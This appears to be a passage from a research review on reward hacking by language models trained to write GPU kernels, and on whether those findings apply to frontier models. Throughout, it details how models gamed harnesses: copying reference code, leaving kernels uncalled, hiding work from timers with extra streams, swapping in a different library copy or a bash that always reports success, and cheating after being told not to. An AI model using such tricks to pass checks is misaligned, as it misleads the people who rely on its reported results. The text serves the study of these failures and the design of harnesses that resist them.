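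The true catch rate may well have been below 60%. Li, Sun and colleagues ran the judge only when the reward jumped sharply, so it might never have checked hacks with modest gains. They also don't explain how they calculated the figure. Counting the hacks a judge missed requires finding them some other way, and the total would leave out any that nobody noticed. They don't give a false-positive rate either, so we don't know how much legitimate code the judge rejected.

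Another safeguard limited the effect of sudden jumps by capping the normalised reward at 1.5. Li, Sun and colleagues justify this value by saying that a 1.5-times speedup is already significant. But the normalised reward is measured in standard deviations, not speedups, so their explanation doesn't match the formula. The cap may still have helped, but it could only reduce the reward for a hack that went undetected.

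A few missed hacks could noticeably change CUDA-L1's reported average speedup. That average was 3.12, but the median was 1.42 and the largest speedup was 120. Without that one result, the average would be about 2.65. A speedup of 120 isn't proof of a hack, but Li, Sun and colleagues included all 100 Level 2 tasks in the average, even the three that code can pass by returning zeros. The median is a safer guide to what the model achieved.

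Judges do better in some other settings. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous hacks by coding agents, while extra hidden tests added little. The hacks studied included edits to the test files, which an agent rarely has a good reason to make. Good CUDA programmers, however, routinely use extra streams, so a judge's success at spotting test edits is weak evidence that it can spot hacks that use extra streams.

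Zhang and colleagues checked kernels with a combination of stricter tests and two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They started with 453 kernels, written by five models, that had passed correctness tests on four kinds of input and beaten a faster PyTorch baseline. The audit confirmed six remaining hacks, or 1.3%. This suggests that good tests remove most hacks, or at least most of those a judge can recognise from the source code. One weakness is that GPT-5.5 was both a judge and one of the models being tested.

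### Outside audits of accepted kernels

Other groups have retested kernels that a test harness had already accepted. They found failure rates far higher than 1.3%, but a failure isn't necessarily a hack.

Li, Song and colleagues audited 716 kernels and six validators, the programs that decide whether to accept a kernel. They checked whether each kernel's output was correct on a wider range of inputs, whether a forbidden library routine did the core computation, and whether the timer covered the whole computation. Of the kernels that each validator had accepted and they could classify, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed the audit.

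The auditors' test for library use is more informative than a launch check. They run the answer, replace the output of a suspect library routine with random noise and see whether the final result changes. In the hack where PyTorch multiplies two matrices and a Triton kernel copies the result, the noise would appear in the final result, which would show that the answer depends on PyTorch. The auditors then check whether the task's rules allow that.

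The 716 kernels include some that Li, Song and colleagues constructed as test cases, and an ordinary numerical error also counts as a failure, so the audit does not show that more than half of all accepted kernels are hacks. Each validator also wrongly rejected between 9 and 21 of the 172 kernels that passed the audit. In training, such a mistake would give a genuine kernel the same zero reward as a hack.

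A stricter check also accepts fewer kernels. Li, Song and colleagues used their audit to try to select one kernel for each of 232 tasks. It found an acceptable kernel for only 62 tasks (26.7%), and at most 3.2% of those kernels were unsafe. The six existing validators accepted a kernel for between 40.1% and 90.5% of the tasks, but 15.1% to 40.5% of the kernels they selected were unsafe.

Even this audit is weak against the stream hack. It measures the time with and without an instruction to wait for all streams. It withholds approval if waiting makes the time at least three times as long and there is other evidence of the hack. A stream hack that only doubled the apparent speed would therefore get past this check. Li, Song and colleagues don't let the check fail a kernel outright, because they couldn't show on a known example that it was reliable enough.

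*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports a similar failure rate, 62.1%, for accepted kernels in its main collection. A second audit of a sample of these kernels on a different version of PyTorch found a rate of 68.6%, so the result doesn't depend on one software version. The paper also covers kernels from Sakana's public archive, and the breakdown of those results shows that a headline rate can be misleading.

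All the Sakana kernels failed the audit at first, mostly because they supported only one level of numerical precision, as Sakana had intended. Of the 213 kernels, 43 also failed for other reasons, some for more than one. Of these, 37 couldn't handle other input shapes, 9 mishandled extremely small numbers, 4 gave results that varied between runs, and 1 silently produced wrong values. Supporting only one input shape is a problem for someone who wants a general-purpose kernel, but KernelBench tasks call for that specialisation. The audit doesn't show that the one kernel with wrong values was a hack.

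Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels allows another kind of check. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes how its researchers filtered the archive before comparing it with their own system. For each of 59 tasks, they reviewed the code of the fastest kernel that Sakana had marked as correct. If it gamed the benchmark or only called PyTorch, they moved on to the next fastest. They didn't need to run any kernels for this, but they did need the slower ones, which Sakana had also published.

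A similar audit of Kevin would be valuable, since its reward for speedup had no upper limit and its developers did not report how often it hacked the reward. Li, Wang and colleagues compared Kevin with AutoTriton and reported that Kevin solved 88% of Level 1 tasks and 86% of Level 2 tasks within ten tries. But they measured only correctness and speed, and Kevin had trained on 180 of the 200 tasks in those two levels.

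### What released weights make possible

Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders generate new answers, change the prompt and apply detectors that didn't exist when the developer wrote the report, whereas published kernels let them test only the answers the developer chose to release. Two other groups used AutoTriton's weights to show that its developers had counted only the most obvious hacks.

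Researchers could also use the weights to settle the main question about AutoTriton's 1% on Level 2, which is how much the permissive prompt contributed to it. They could give the model the same tasks with a prompt that explicitly requires Triton for every operation, then apply the same verifier. If the share of complete answers rose sharply, the permissive prompt would explain much of the original result. If it stayed near 1%, AutoTriton either can't write complete kernels for these tasks or doesn't follow the instruction. Ten answers to each of 100 tasks would be enough for a first test.

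A researcher would need to sample about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a rare hack that occurs once in 1,000 answers. Generating that many is feasible with an 8-billion-parameter model, and they would be far more informative than the two or three examples that fit in a paper.

Outsiders can learn little from a model's final weights about what happened during training. A hack may have spread and then disappeared after the researchers changed the reward. AutoTriton's published model is the one trained with the format rule, so outsiders can't use it to study the run that ended with 25 answers that contained no kernel. They would need saved copies of the model from that run, or the means to repeat it.

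Dr. Kernel comes closest to giving other groups what they need to check its results. Liu and colleagues released the training code, data, test environment and models. A group with enough GPUs could repeat the 300-step run, using the hack check only to count hacks every few steps and not to influence training. Repeating the experiment several times would show how much the results vary.

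## How much capability each kind of hack needs

Most of the hacks in these reports take very little skill. Any model that can copy a few lines of Python can submit the reference implementation, while the stream trick takes some fluency in GPU programming. The kernel projects can't show whether hacks get subtler as models get stronger, because none of them trained models of several sizes under one harness and published hack counts for each.

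### What the author of each hack has to know

The table runs roughly from the least to the most knowledge needed to write each hack on purpose.

| Hack | What the author must be able to write | What must be true of the harness for it to pay | How it could arise by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied reference | Code that is already in the prompt | It accepts PyTorch | The model can't write the kernel, or ignores the instruction |
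| `try`/`except` around the kernel | Basic Python error handling | It accepts PyTorch | Ordinary defensive programming |
| Uncalled kernel | Something that looks like a kernel | It checks that a kernel exists, but not that it runs | The model forgets the launch code, or leaves in the prompt's example |
| Branch on training mode | A test of a common PyTorch flag | It times the code with the flag on, and its correctness test misses the skipped step | Confusion with layers that do change during training |
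| Cache keyed on memory address | A lookup table and a call that returns an address | Its timer reuses the same input, and its correctness test lets old results through | A real optimisation with a faulty key |
| Extra CUDA streams | Code that runs GPU work in parallel | Its timer covers only one stream | A real optimisation with a missing wait |

An uncalled kernel is easier to write in Triton than in CUDA. Triton compiles a kernel only when the program first launches it, so a kernel that never runs just has to be valid Python. Loading a CUDA answer normally compiles all its kernels, so even an uncalled one has to be valid CUDA.

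The training-mode branch is harder to explain as a habit. Layer normalisation, the task in Dr. Kernel's example, does the same computation whether or not the network is training, so there was no ordinary reason to skip it in one mode. PyTorch programmers do check the training flag for some operations, such as dropout, which randomly zeroes some values during training, and a confused model might have copied the pattern from there.

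Caches and streams both have legitimate uses. A programmer might cache a rearranged copy of a network's weights, for example, because the weights don't change between calls. CUDA-L1's cache instead stored the output under the memory address of the input. PyTorch routinely reuses freed memory for new data, so a different input can have the same address and get the old output. A programmer who overlooked this could write the same cache by honest mistake.

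The stream hack could also begin as a mistake. Code that moves work to a second stream should make the main stream wait for the result, but programmers sometimes forget this step. Normally the bug causes wrong output, because the program reads the result before it is ready. KernelBench hid the bug by later waiting for all streams to finish, so an author could get a false speedup without thinking about the timer.

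Neither Kevin's nor CUDA-L1's published prompt contains the timing code, but both give the model feedback on speed. Kevin's prompt includes the speedup of the previous correct answer, and CUDA-L1's includes earlier answers with their scores and a request to explain which are fastest and why. A model could therefore learn that extra streams score well without learning that the timer misses them. It would still need to sometimes write working code that uses extra streams, or training would have nothing to reinforce.

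### Kevin's change of model

Baronio and colleagues write that reward hacking typically emerges when a task is beyond the model's capabilities, so they switched from a 7-billion-parameter model to QwQ-32B. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for this view, although that paper also predicts that reward hacking will become more common as agents and environments grow more complex.

The opposite explanation is that more capable models find more exploits. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, is an early statement of this view, and Khalifa and colleagues cite it for that claim. Pan and colleagues trained agents on simulated tasks such as traffic control. The more capable agents often scored higher on the reward they were given but lower on the intended goal.

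If models hack because they are weak, a stronger base model should hack less, but if they hack because they are capable, a stronger base model needs a more secure harness.

Kevin's switch from a smaller model to QwQ-32B is weak evidence that limited capability causes hacking. The models also differed in training, since the smaller one had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, while QwQ-32B had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Baronio and colleagues also don't report how often either model hacked.

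The hacks did become subtler, from copying the whole reference to leaving only the convolution in PyTorch. This fits the strength explanation, but the model's weakness can explain it too. QwQ-32B could write a ReLU kernel but probably struggled to write a fast convolution, so it may have left that part to PyTorch. Before training, only 11% of its attempts on new tasks succeeded.

AutoTriton, with 8 billion parameters, also left convolutions to PyTorch, so this hack doesn't require 32 billion either. The training-mode branch, which is more elaborate than anything reported for QwQ-32B, probably came from an 8-billion-parameter model as well. The kernel reports therefore don't show that hacks become more sophisticated as models get larger, at least between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

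Woo and colleagues give the best comparison of model sizes in kernel writing, although their models had no kernel training. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters solved 23%, 35% and 62% of Level 1 tasks under the strict check, so size clearly helped them write correct kernels. But the share of Level 2 tasks with a valid answer stayed between 31% and 40% from 8 billion to 685 billion parameters. The tendency to leave work to PyTorch, which the prompt allowed, therefore doesn't seem to depend on size.

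CUDA-L1 is the main kernel evidence that timing hacks need a stronger model, because its model was the largest and produced the best-documented timing hack. But its reward also made timing hacks worthwhile, unlike the rewards for most of the smaller models. Bai and colleagues come closest to a proper comparison, having trained DICE models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They saw more answers with unused kernels from weaker models but gave no counts by size.

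### Training models of different sizes

Outside kernel writing, several groups have trained models of different sizes on the same flawed reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the clearest decline with size. Their models looked at an image and a question, and had to decide whether to answer or refuse for safety reasons. The reward scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model then judged which outputs were hacks:

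| Model size | Share of outputs judged to be hacks |
|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement had occurred by 8 billion parameters. Even at 32 billion, the judge preferred the answers from before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of cases. A reward that also compared answers with a reference cut the smallest model's hacking rate by 17 percentage points, to 25.5%, while doubling the model's size cut it by 9 points.

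With a cruder loophole, whether hacking declined with model size depended on the training method. Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. With GRPO, the method most of the kernel projects use, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% at all the sizes they compared. With DAPO, another reinforcement-learning method, it fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion.

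*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no clear effect of size. It describes training Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical tasks, with a weak language model as the grader. The undeserved share of the new credit the grader awarded rose by about 25 percentage points during training at all three sizes.

Khalifa and colleagues got a less orderly result with their number puzzles, where model family and training data mattered at least as much as size. After fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B hacked in fewer than 20% of their answers, far less than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly hacked at all, and Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% when at least 5% of its fine-tuning examples were hacks.

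Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without any fine-tuning, changed the puzzle's target number in about 60% of its answers. This is a problem-altering hack, the same broad kind as CUDA-L1's reduced batch sizes. Such a small model could do it because it was allowed to edit the file that defined the puzzle. Hacks of this kind may depend more on what the harness lets the model change than on the model's ability.

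A model's size may also affect how hard it is to remove a hack it has learned. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), models that already had a hacking habit were trained further on labels they had helped generate. This reduced hacking in 58% of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of the runs with 70-billion-parameter models, where hacking increased on average. The paper's hypothesis is that larger models carry out hacks more coherently, which makes the habit harder to disrupt. The 70-billion-parameter result comes from only ten runs for each type of misbehaviour, and it concerns removing a hack rather than finding one.

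### When the honest task is too hard

The weakness explanation makes a prediction that researchers can test without changing the model. If they make the honest task harder, hacking should increase.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The model wrote short texts under rules such as "no commas", and secretly received extra reward for using the word "silver". When it had to satisfy every rule to earn the normal reward, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" reached half of the answers in 38 steps. With seven rules and credit for each one it satisfied, "silver" took 77 steps to reach half of the answers.

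But making the task very easy also sped up the hack. With only the easiest rule, which the model already satisfied, "silver" appeared in half of the answers after 47 steps. Prime Intellect argues that a hack spreads fastest when the model has little else to gain, because it either can't improve at the task or has nothing left to improve. Kernel writing is closer to the first case, since many genuine kernels fail and a working one has to beat PyTorch to outscore a copy.

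Prime Intellect also concludes that a 3-billion-parameter model hacked more slowly than a larger one. But without extra instructions in the prompt, hacking took off at nearly the same step in both models, 66 in the larger and 64 in the smaller. The gap was larger only when the prompt included extra instructions about what to write or how to score well.

Tests of finished models show why the comparison has to account for task difficulty. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models coding tasks that they can't pass honestly, so every pass is a cheat. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 54.0% of one set of tasks. Newer Claude models were an exception, cheating less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Being better at honest programming can't help on an impossible task, so this design leaves out the main way capability should reduce hacking.

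In nine of the 154 problems that Gabor and colleagues used, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions, and a few were practically impossible to pass honestly. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, hard-coded test answers in four of these nine problems, but in only 0.7% of the ordinary ones. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less, but Gabor and colleagues point out that they may instead hack on harder tasks than those in the benchmark.

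*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that weaker models hack more, but its measure mixes hacking with ordinary failure. The study asked coding agents to build programs such as databases, then compared their pass rate on visible tests of single features with their pass rate on hidden tests that combined features. Every model did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did worse on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers, which is plainly a hack. But an agent that honestly builds each feature and can't make them work together also has a large gap between the two scores, and weaker models would be expected to fail this way more often.

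### Why simple and subtle hacks may follow different trends

To gain from a hack, a model has to be able to write it, and the hack has to score better than the model's honest work. A more capable model can write hacks more easily, but its honest work also scores better, so a hack is less likely to beat it. This could explain why some experiments find more hacking in stronger models and others find less.

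*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives the clearest example of how much the difficulty of the hack matters. Five models played Wordle on a computer that also held a file with the solution. The file was in plain view at the easiest of six levels, and encrypted and hidden among many folders at the hardest. Qwen-3.6 and Kimi-2.5 used the file in every run at the easiest level and in none at the other five. The other three models also hacked less as the file became harder to get at. Testing Qwen-3.6 at only one level would therefore suggest that it either always cheats or never does.

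In kernel tasks, the reference is in plain view, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters can easily copy it. Much smaller models probably can too. Deng and colleagues saw comparably simple hacks in Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, which replaced the test function or hard-coded the example answers. They fitted a simulator to training runs of the smaller model, then used it with the larger model's starting behaviour to predict when hacking would take over in the larger model. The predicted median step was off by 11.3% on average, so these hacks seem to spread in much the same way at both sizes.

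Once nearly every model can write a hack, extra capability mainly improves their honest solutions. I therefore expect plain copying to decline in models that can often beat PyTorch, if the tasks stay the same.

The stream hack could depend on capability differently. It might be absent in models that rarely use streams, appear in models that use them often, and decline only if legitimate kernels become fast enough to compete with a false speedup. That decline seems unlikely when the reward has no cap. This is a prediction from the mechanism, and the kernel projects provide no data to test it. They do support a low capability threshold for the simple hacks. They don't show that simple and subtle hacks rise or fall together, so a stronger model that has stopped copying PyTorch may still exploit the timer.

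### Producing a hack and intending one

A model can learn a hack without intending to cheat. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the 1-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a bonus for using the word "Tuesday". The model wasn't told about the bonus, so it is hard to see how it could have planned to collect it. Stories that happened to contain the word scored higher, so training made them more common, and their share rose from 0.16% to 47.7% after 100 training steps. Kernels that lack a needed wait between two GPU streams could become more common in the same way.

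Inferring intent from the code alone is risky. Deng and colleagues tell the model that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate its answer, but don't show it the function. If the model solves the problem and also writes its own weak version of `run_tests()`, they count the answer as a hack because it shows "the intent to hack". They define a version as harmful if it is strictly weaker than the real tests, which typically contain dozens of cases. A model that innocently added three sensible checks could therefore meet this definition.

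Some of the hacked kernels are stronger evidence than others that the model planned to cheat. A `try`/`except` has an obvious honest purpose. An honest purpose is harder to find for an empty class that replaces a CUDA implementation with the reference, or for a kernel that only copies PyTorch's finished result. Unsloth's report that a 20-billion-parameter model edited the timer would be even stronger evidence if the code were available. But training reinforces whatever passes the checks, so even code with no honest purpose doesn't prove that the model had a plan.

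The models' written reasoning could show whether they planned to hack, but none of the kernel projects reports searching it for such plans. Baronio and colleagues examined Kevin's reasoning for signs of instability, such as strange opening words. Woo and colleagues reward TritonRL's reasoning separately from its code, based on the speedup the code achieves, and use their judge to check the code.

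CUDA-L1 may have produced the most useful evidence. It required the model to begin each answer by analyzing why some earlier answers were faster than others. When one of those earlier answers used the stream trick, the model might have written that the streams let work overlap, which would suggest an honest misunderstanding, or that the timer failed to measure them, which would show that it understood the loophole. CUDA-L1 doesn't publish any of these analyses for hacked answers.

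The published prompt also forbids caching, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that rule was there when the model began to cache results. If it was, the model broke an explicit instruction, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

A model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its behaviour, so an experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could take a model that has learned the stream trick and tell it, in half of the prompts, that the timer now waits for every stream. If the model still added streams that didn't help in those prompts, the trick would look like a habit left over from training. If it stopped, that would be much better evidence of intent, because its use of the trick would depend on what it was told about the timer.

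## Whether the findings carry over to frontier training

The fallback hacks also appear in stronger models. Researchers who trained GPT-5 to write kernels list nearly the same tricks that 8-billion-parameter models used, and other frontier models have fooled timers and gamed tests on other tasks. The kernel projects' hacking rates and step counts depend on the starting model, the reward and the hack checks, so they don't carry over. Most published rates for frontier models come from tests of finished models, so we know little about how often these models hack during training.

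### GPT-5 on the same task

The closest comparison comes from Makora, a company that builds tools for generating GPU code. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's GPT-5 to write Triton kernels. On an extended version of KernelBench with 264 tasks, the model solved 77.0% of tasks on the first attempt, up from 43.7% before the training.

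They describe six kinds of hack, five of which have a close match among the smaller models:

| Makora's name | What the code does | Closest match in a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's own operator | Copied reference in Kevin's early runs |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Uncalled kernels in AutoTriton, Dr. Kernel and DICE |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch compute the result, then copies it with a Triton kernel | Dummy kernel in TritonRL |
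| No-op kernel | Uses a kernel to add zeros or multiply by ones | TritonRL's judge has a rule against adding zero |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Kevin's `try`/`except`, which also keeps a PyTorch route |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | None reported |

All six examples are fallback hacks. Tehrani and colleagues report no timing hacks and don't say how often any of the six occurred. They also experimented with smaller Qwen models and don't say which model wrote each example, so some may not be GPT-5's. Any that GPT-5 did write could date from before the kernel training, since the finished model it started from might already write such code.

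The first hack check reads the code without running it. It starts from the class that the harness calls, follows every name the code mentions, and requires at least one of them to be a kernel. This catches the baseline and forgotten kernels. The other four hacks mention a kernel, even if it is in a branch that never runs, so they will probably pass the check.

GPT-5 then judges the answers that pass, using a prompt that describes the known hacks and lets it flag new ones. Tehrani and colleagues don't report the judge's error rate. Using GPT-5 to judge a model trained from GPT-5 is also a weakness, because the two may overlook the same problems.

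When Makora tried Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, the reward soon levelled off. Makora suggests that these models could write kernels for only a limited number of problems, but it doesn't show the training curves. Kevin and Dr. Kernel improved a lot at similar sizes, so the plateau may reflect Makora's training method as well as model size.

### A reward with four levels

ByteDance's *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Seed1.6, a model well above the mid-sized range. Seed1.6 has 230 billion parameters, about a third as many as CUDA-L1's base model, but uses only 23 billion for any one token. It works as an agent, with up to 150 turns to edit files, compile its code and measure the code's speed.

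The reward has only four possible values:

- −1 for a wrong answer
- 1 for a correct answer that isn't clearly faster than PyTorch
- 2 for a correct answer more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch
- 3 for a correct answer more than 5% faster than both ordinary PyTorch and PyTorch's compiler

Makora's reward is smoother but also has a ceiling. A correct answer gets σ(speedup − 0.8), where σ is the logistic function, which never exceeds 1, and the speedup is relative to compiled PyTorch. To compare these rewards with Kevin's, suppose a task takes ordinary PyTorch 100 milliseconds and compiled PyTorch 70. Without any hack checks, the scores would be:

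| Answer | Kevin | Makora | CUDA Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Genuine kernel, 200 ms | 0.8 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Plain copy of the reference, 100 ms | 1.3 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Genuine kernel, 35 ms | 3.2 | 0.77 | 3 |
| Timing hack, apparent time 0.1 ms | 1,000 | 1.00 | 3 |

Under CUDA Agent's reward, a timing hack earns no more than a good kernel. A copy scores higher than a slow genuine kernel under the other two rewards, but not under this one. However, a copy still scores 2 points more than a failed attempt, so the harness needs a separate rule against copying.

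Dai and colleagues describe five measures against hacking:

- File permissions prevent the agent from changing the test and timing scripts.
- The harness blocks calls to PyTorch's library of neural-network functions while the answer runs.
- Each answer has to match the reference on five random inputs.
- The timer waits for the GPU to finish, and it averages repeated runs after a warm-up.
- The agent can't search the web.

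The third and fourth are close to KernelBench's normal procedure, although properly waiting for the GPU should stop the extra-stream trick. The file permissions matter more here than in Kevin's set-up because this agent can run shell commands. It is instructed to run the test scripts with `sudo`, which gives a command administrator rights, so the permissions protect the scripts only if the agent can't use `sudo` for anything else.

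Passing a convolution to NVIDIA's code can also be a hack under one project's rules and the prescribed solution under another's. Baronio and colleagues gave Kevin no reward for leaving a convolution to PyTorch, which normally passes it to NVIDIA's cuDNN library. CUDA Agent's instructions forbid the PyTorch call but require cuDNN for convolutions.

Dai and colleagues call their environment "non-hackable" but report neither successful hacks nor blocked attempts. They also trained a comparison model with the raw speedup as its reward, and it beat compiled PyTorch on 60.4% of tasks, compared with 96.8% for the model trained with the four-level reward. They attribute the difference to outliers and a bias towards easy kernels. Hacks could produce outliers, but Dai and colleagues don't say whether any did.

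Their results also help show how much GPT-5 could have gained by copying the PyTorch code. Across the models they tested, ordinary PyTorch seems to have run at about 70–80% of compiled PyTorch's speed. Makora reports that GPT-5's correct kernels averaged 73% of compiled speed before training and 81% afterwards. The GPUs and benchmark versions differed, but a copy would probably have scored about as well as GPT-5's typical genuine kernel. CUDA Agent's final model had much less to gain from copying because it beat the compiler on nearly every task.

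### Frontier models and speed measurements

Frontier models have cheated on timing measurements in tasks other than kernel writing. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a task in which the model had to speed up the training of a language model. It found a function that ran outside the timed section and moved the computation there, so the timed call only looked up the result. CUDA-L1's extra streams also kept work out of the measured time, but this hack requires no knowledge of GPU streams. The summary calls the hack new but doesn't report how often it occurred.

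An open model can also learn a timing hack through reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120B on coding tasks with many loopholes. The hacks they found included computing answers before a timer started. However, 120 billion parameters is still well above the mid-sized range.

Some of the clearest rates of reward hacking come from OpenAI's o3. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication of work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, o3 hacked in all 10 runs when asked to make a training script faster. It hacked in 3 of 10 when the instruction described the situation more fully. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs.

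Telling a model not to cheat can have little effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's June 2025 results for several versions of a prompt. The model hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 70% when the prompt also said "Please do not reward hack." It hacked in 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. All the percentages are multiples of 5, which suggests about 20 runs per prompt, so the differences may be noise. Still, the model often hacked after being explicitly asked not to, which agrees with CUDA-L1's finding that instructions alone weren't enough.

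*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* covers frontier models on GSO, a benchmark for speeding up real software projects. GPT-5 judged each attempt several times, and the majority verdict counted. On average, it classified 30% of attempts as hacks. About 18% of all attempts were hacks that also passed the correctness tests, and for o3 the share was 30%.

In the most elaborate case, o3 was supposed to speed up a copy of the NumPy library. It added a file that Python runs automatically at startup, which loaded a different copy of NumPy containing o3's own fast function, so the benchmark measured the wrong copy. This is much more sophisticated than Kevin's empty class, but in both cases the harness failed to run the code it was supposed to test.

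Other cases are less clear. GPT-5 replaced NumPy's exponential function with a table of answers for half-precision numbers. Such a table can be correct for every input, because there are only 65,536 half-precision numbers. The researchers call this gaming because the replacement speeds up only the case that some tests use and loses other features of the original function. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether a list of row numbers was consecutive by looking at only three of them, but this shortcut could equally be a careless optimisation.

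GSO counts a task as solved only if the code reaches 95% of a human expert's speedup. At that threshold, the hack rate falls to between 1% and 5%, because most hacks don't speed up the code enough. A threshold would be less useful against CUDA-L1's timing hacks, which produced some of the largest speedups.

### Rewards for passing tests

Most coding tasks reward correct results rather than speed, and frontier models game these tasks too. The coding-tool company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a set of problems from real software projects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) gives a rate for much longer tasks. Rogero's overview adds a figure from METR's work on MirrorCode, another software benchmark.

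| Model | Task | What the evaluators counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | Attempts that found the published fix on the web | 57% | Cursor |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | Attempts that extracted the fix from the project's version history | 9% | Cursor |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode | Attempts in which the model tried to hack | About 80% | Rogero |
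| Frontier agents | Tasks requiring 8 hours or more | Successful runs that involved cheating | At least 16% | METR |

These figures have different denominators, so they don't show which model hacks most. METR's 16% covers only successful runs, for instance, while the MirrorCode figure includes failed attempts to cheat.

Cheating can also make a capability score almost meaningless. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimated length of task the model can complete ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treats the cheating. METR considers none of these estimates reliable. Cheating also made CUDA-L1's 18-fold average speedup unreliable, though on a smaller scale.

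All these results come from finished models, so they don't show how the cheating developed. A model may have learned to cheat from rewards in training, picked it up from text, or worked it out when it encountered the loophole.

Rogero cites some evidence from training itself. In one excerpt of its reasoning, an OpenAI model plans to return success immediately when the input is empty, which is skipped computation in the sense used for kernels. Alibaba's Qwen team found agents looking for other commands after it had blocked certain GitHub actions. When OpenAI and Apollo Research tested o3 on conflicts between what people wanted and what the grader would reward, o3 increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed.

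### Why the findings might carry over

The main argument that the findings carry over is that training reinforces whatever the harness rewards, however large the model is. This supports expecting the same basic mechanism and kinds of hack in frontier training as in the kernel reports. Evidence from GPT-5 strengthens the case that fallback hacks carry over, and Mythos Preview's hack shows that timers are a problem for frontier models too.

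The exact numbers are less likely to carry over. CUDA Agent, for example, used PPO, an older method that compares an answer's score with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. A lone copy could still get a positive advantage under PPO, but the value of 3.87 calculated for Kevin wouldn't apply.

Larger runs also give rare hacks more chances to appear. If CUDA Agent's batch size of 1,024 counts complete attempts, its 150 steps produced about 153,600 of them. A hack that appears once in 100,000 attempts would have a 78% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 19% in Kevin's run. This matters most for timing hacks, since the smaller projects' runs may have been too short for them to appear.

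### Why they might not

A stronger starting model gives training more honest answers to reinforce. GPT-5 solved 43.7% of Makora's tasks at the first attempt, while QwQ-32B succeeded in only 11% of its attempts on Kevin's test tasks, even with eight turns. If every task had these average success rates, all 16 answers in a group would fail about 15% of the time for QwQ-32B, but only about once in 10,000 groups for GPT-5. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so GPT-5 would still fail all 16 attempts on some. But a copy would less often be the only answer in its group to earn any reward. This weakens the case for applying the smaller models' rates of fallback hacking to frontier models.

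Frontier models may also be less likely to try hacks. Yudelson and Ivanov report that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to discover hacks during training without telling it about them. The models they used, gpt-oss-120B and Kimi K2.5, found their first hacks fairly easily.

Training on many kinds of task should also make a model slower to learn a hack that works in only one of them, as EleutherAI's experiments with 26 kinds of exploit suggest.

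But a varied set of tasks can still share a weakness. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one group of tasks so that no single hack would work on all of them, and expected the model to have to study each test. Instead, gpt-oss-120B replaced `bash`, the program that ran the tests' commands, with one that always reported success. The tests all treated this report as a pass, though they had nothing else in common. The hack didn't become dominant before training ended.

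Frontier developers also have the resources to build better harnesses than those of most kernel groups, which started with KernelBench's flaws. CUDA Agent's safeguards would probably have stopped several of the published hacks, including the one that used extra streams. This limits what we can learn from the smaller projects about particular loopholes in frontier training.

Frontier harnesses may still be insecure. According to Rogero, OpenAI models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training, and the company noticed only when the system crashed in July 2026. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training, but within days the models found another way to use the system. A kernel written by an 8-billion-parameter model has far less access than this, so the kernel reports could also understate the problem.

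The strongest objection to applying these findings to frontier training is that fallback hacks need a working program to copy. Someone who asks for a new app or a scientific analysis usually can't supply a finished version, so a model would need another way to get the reward.

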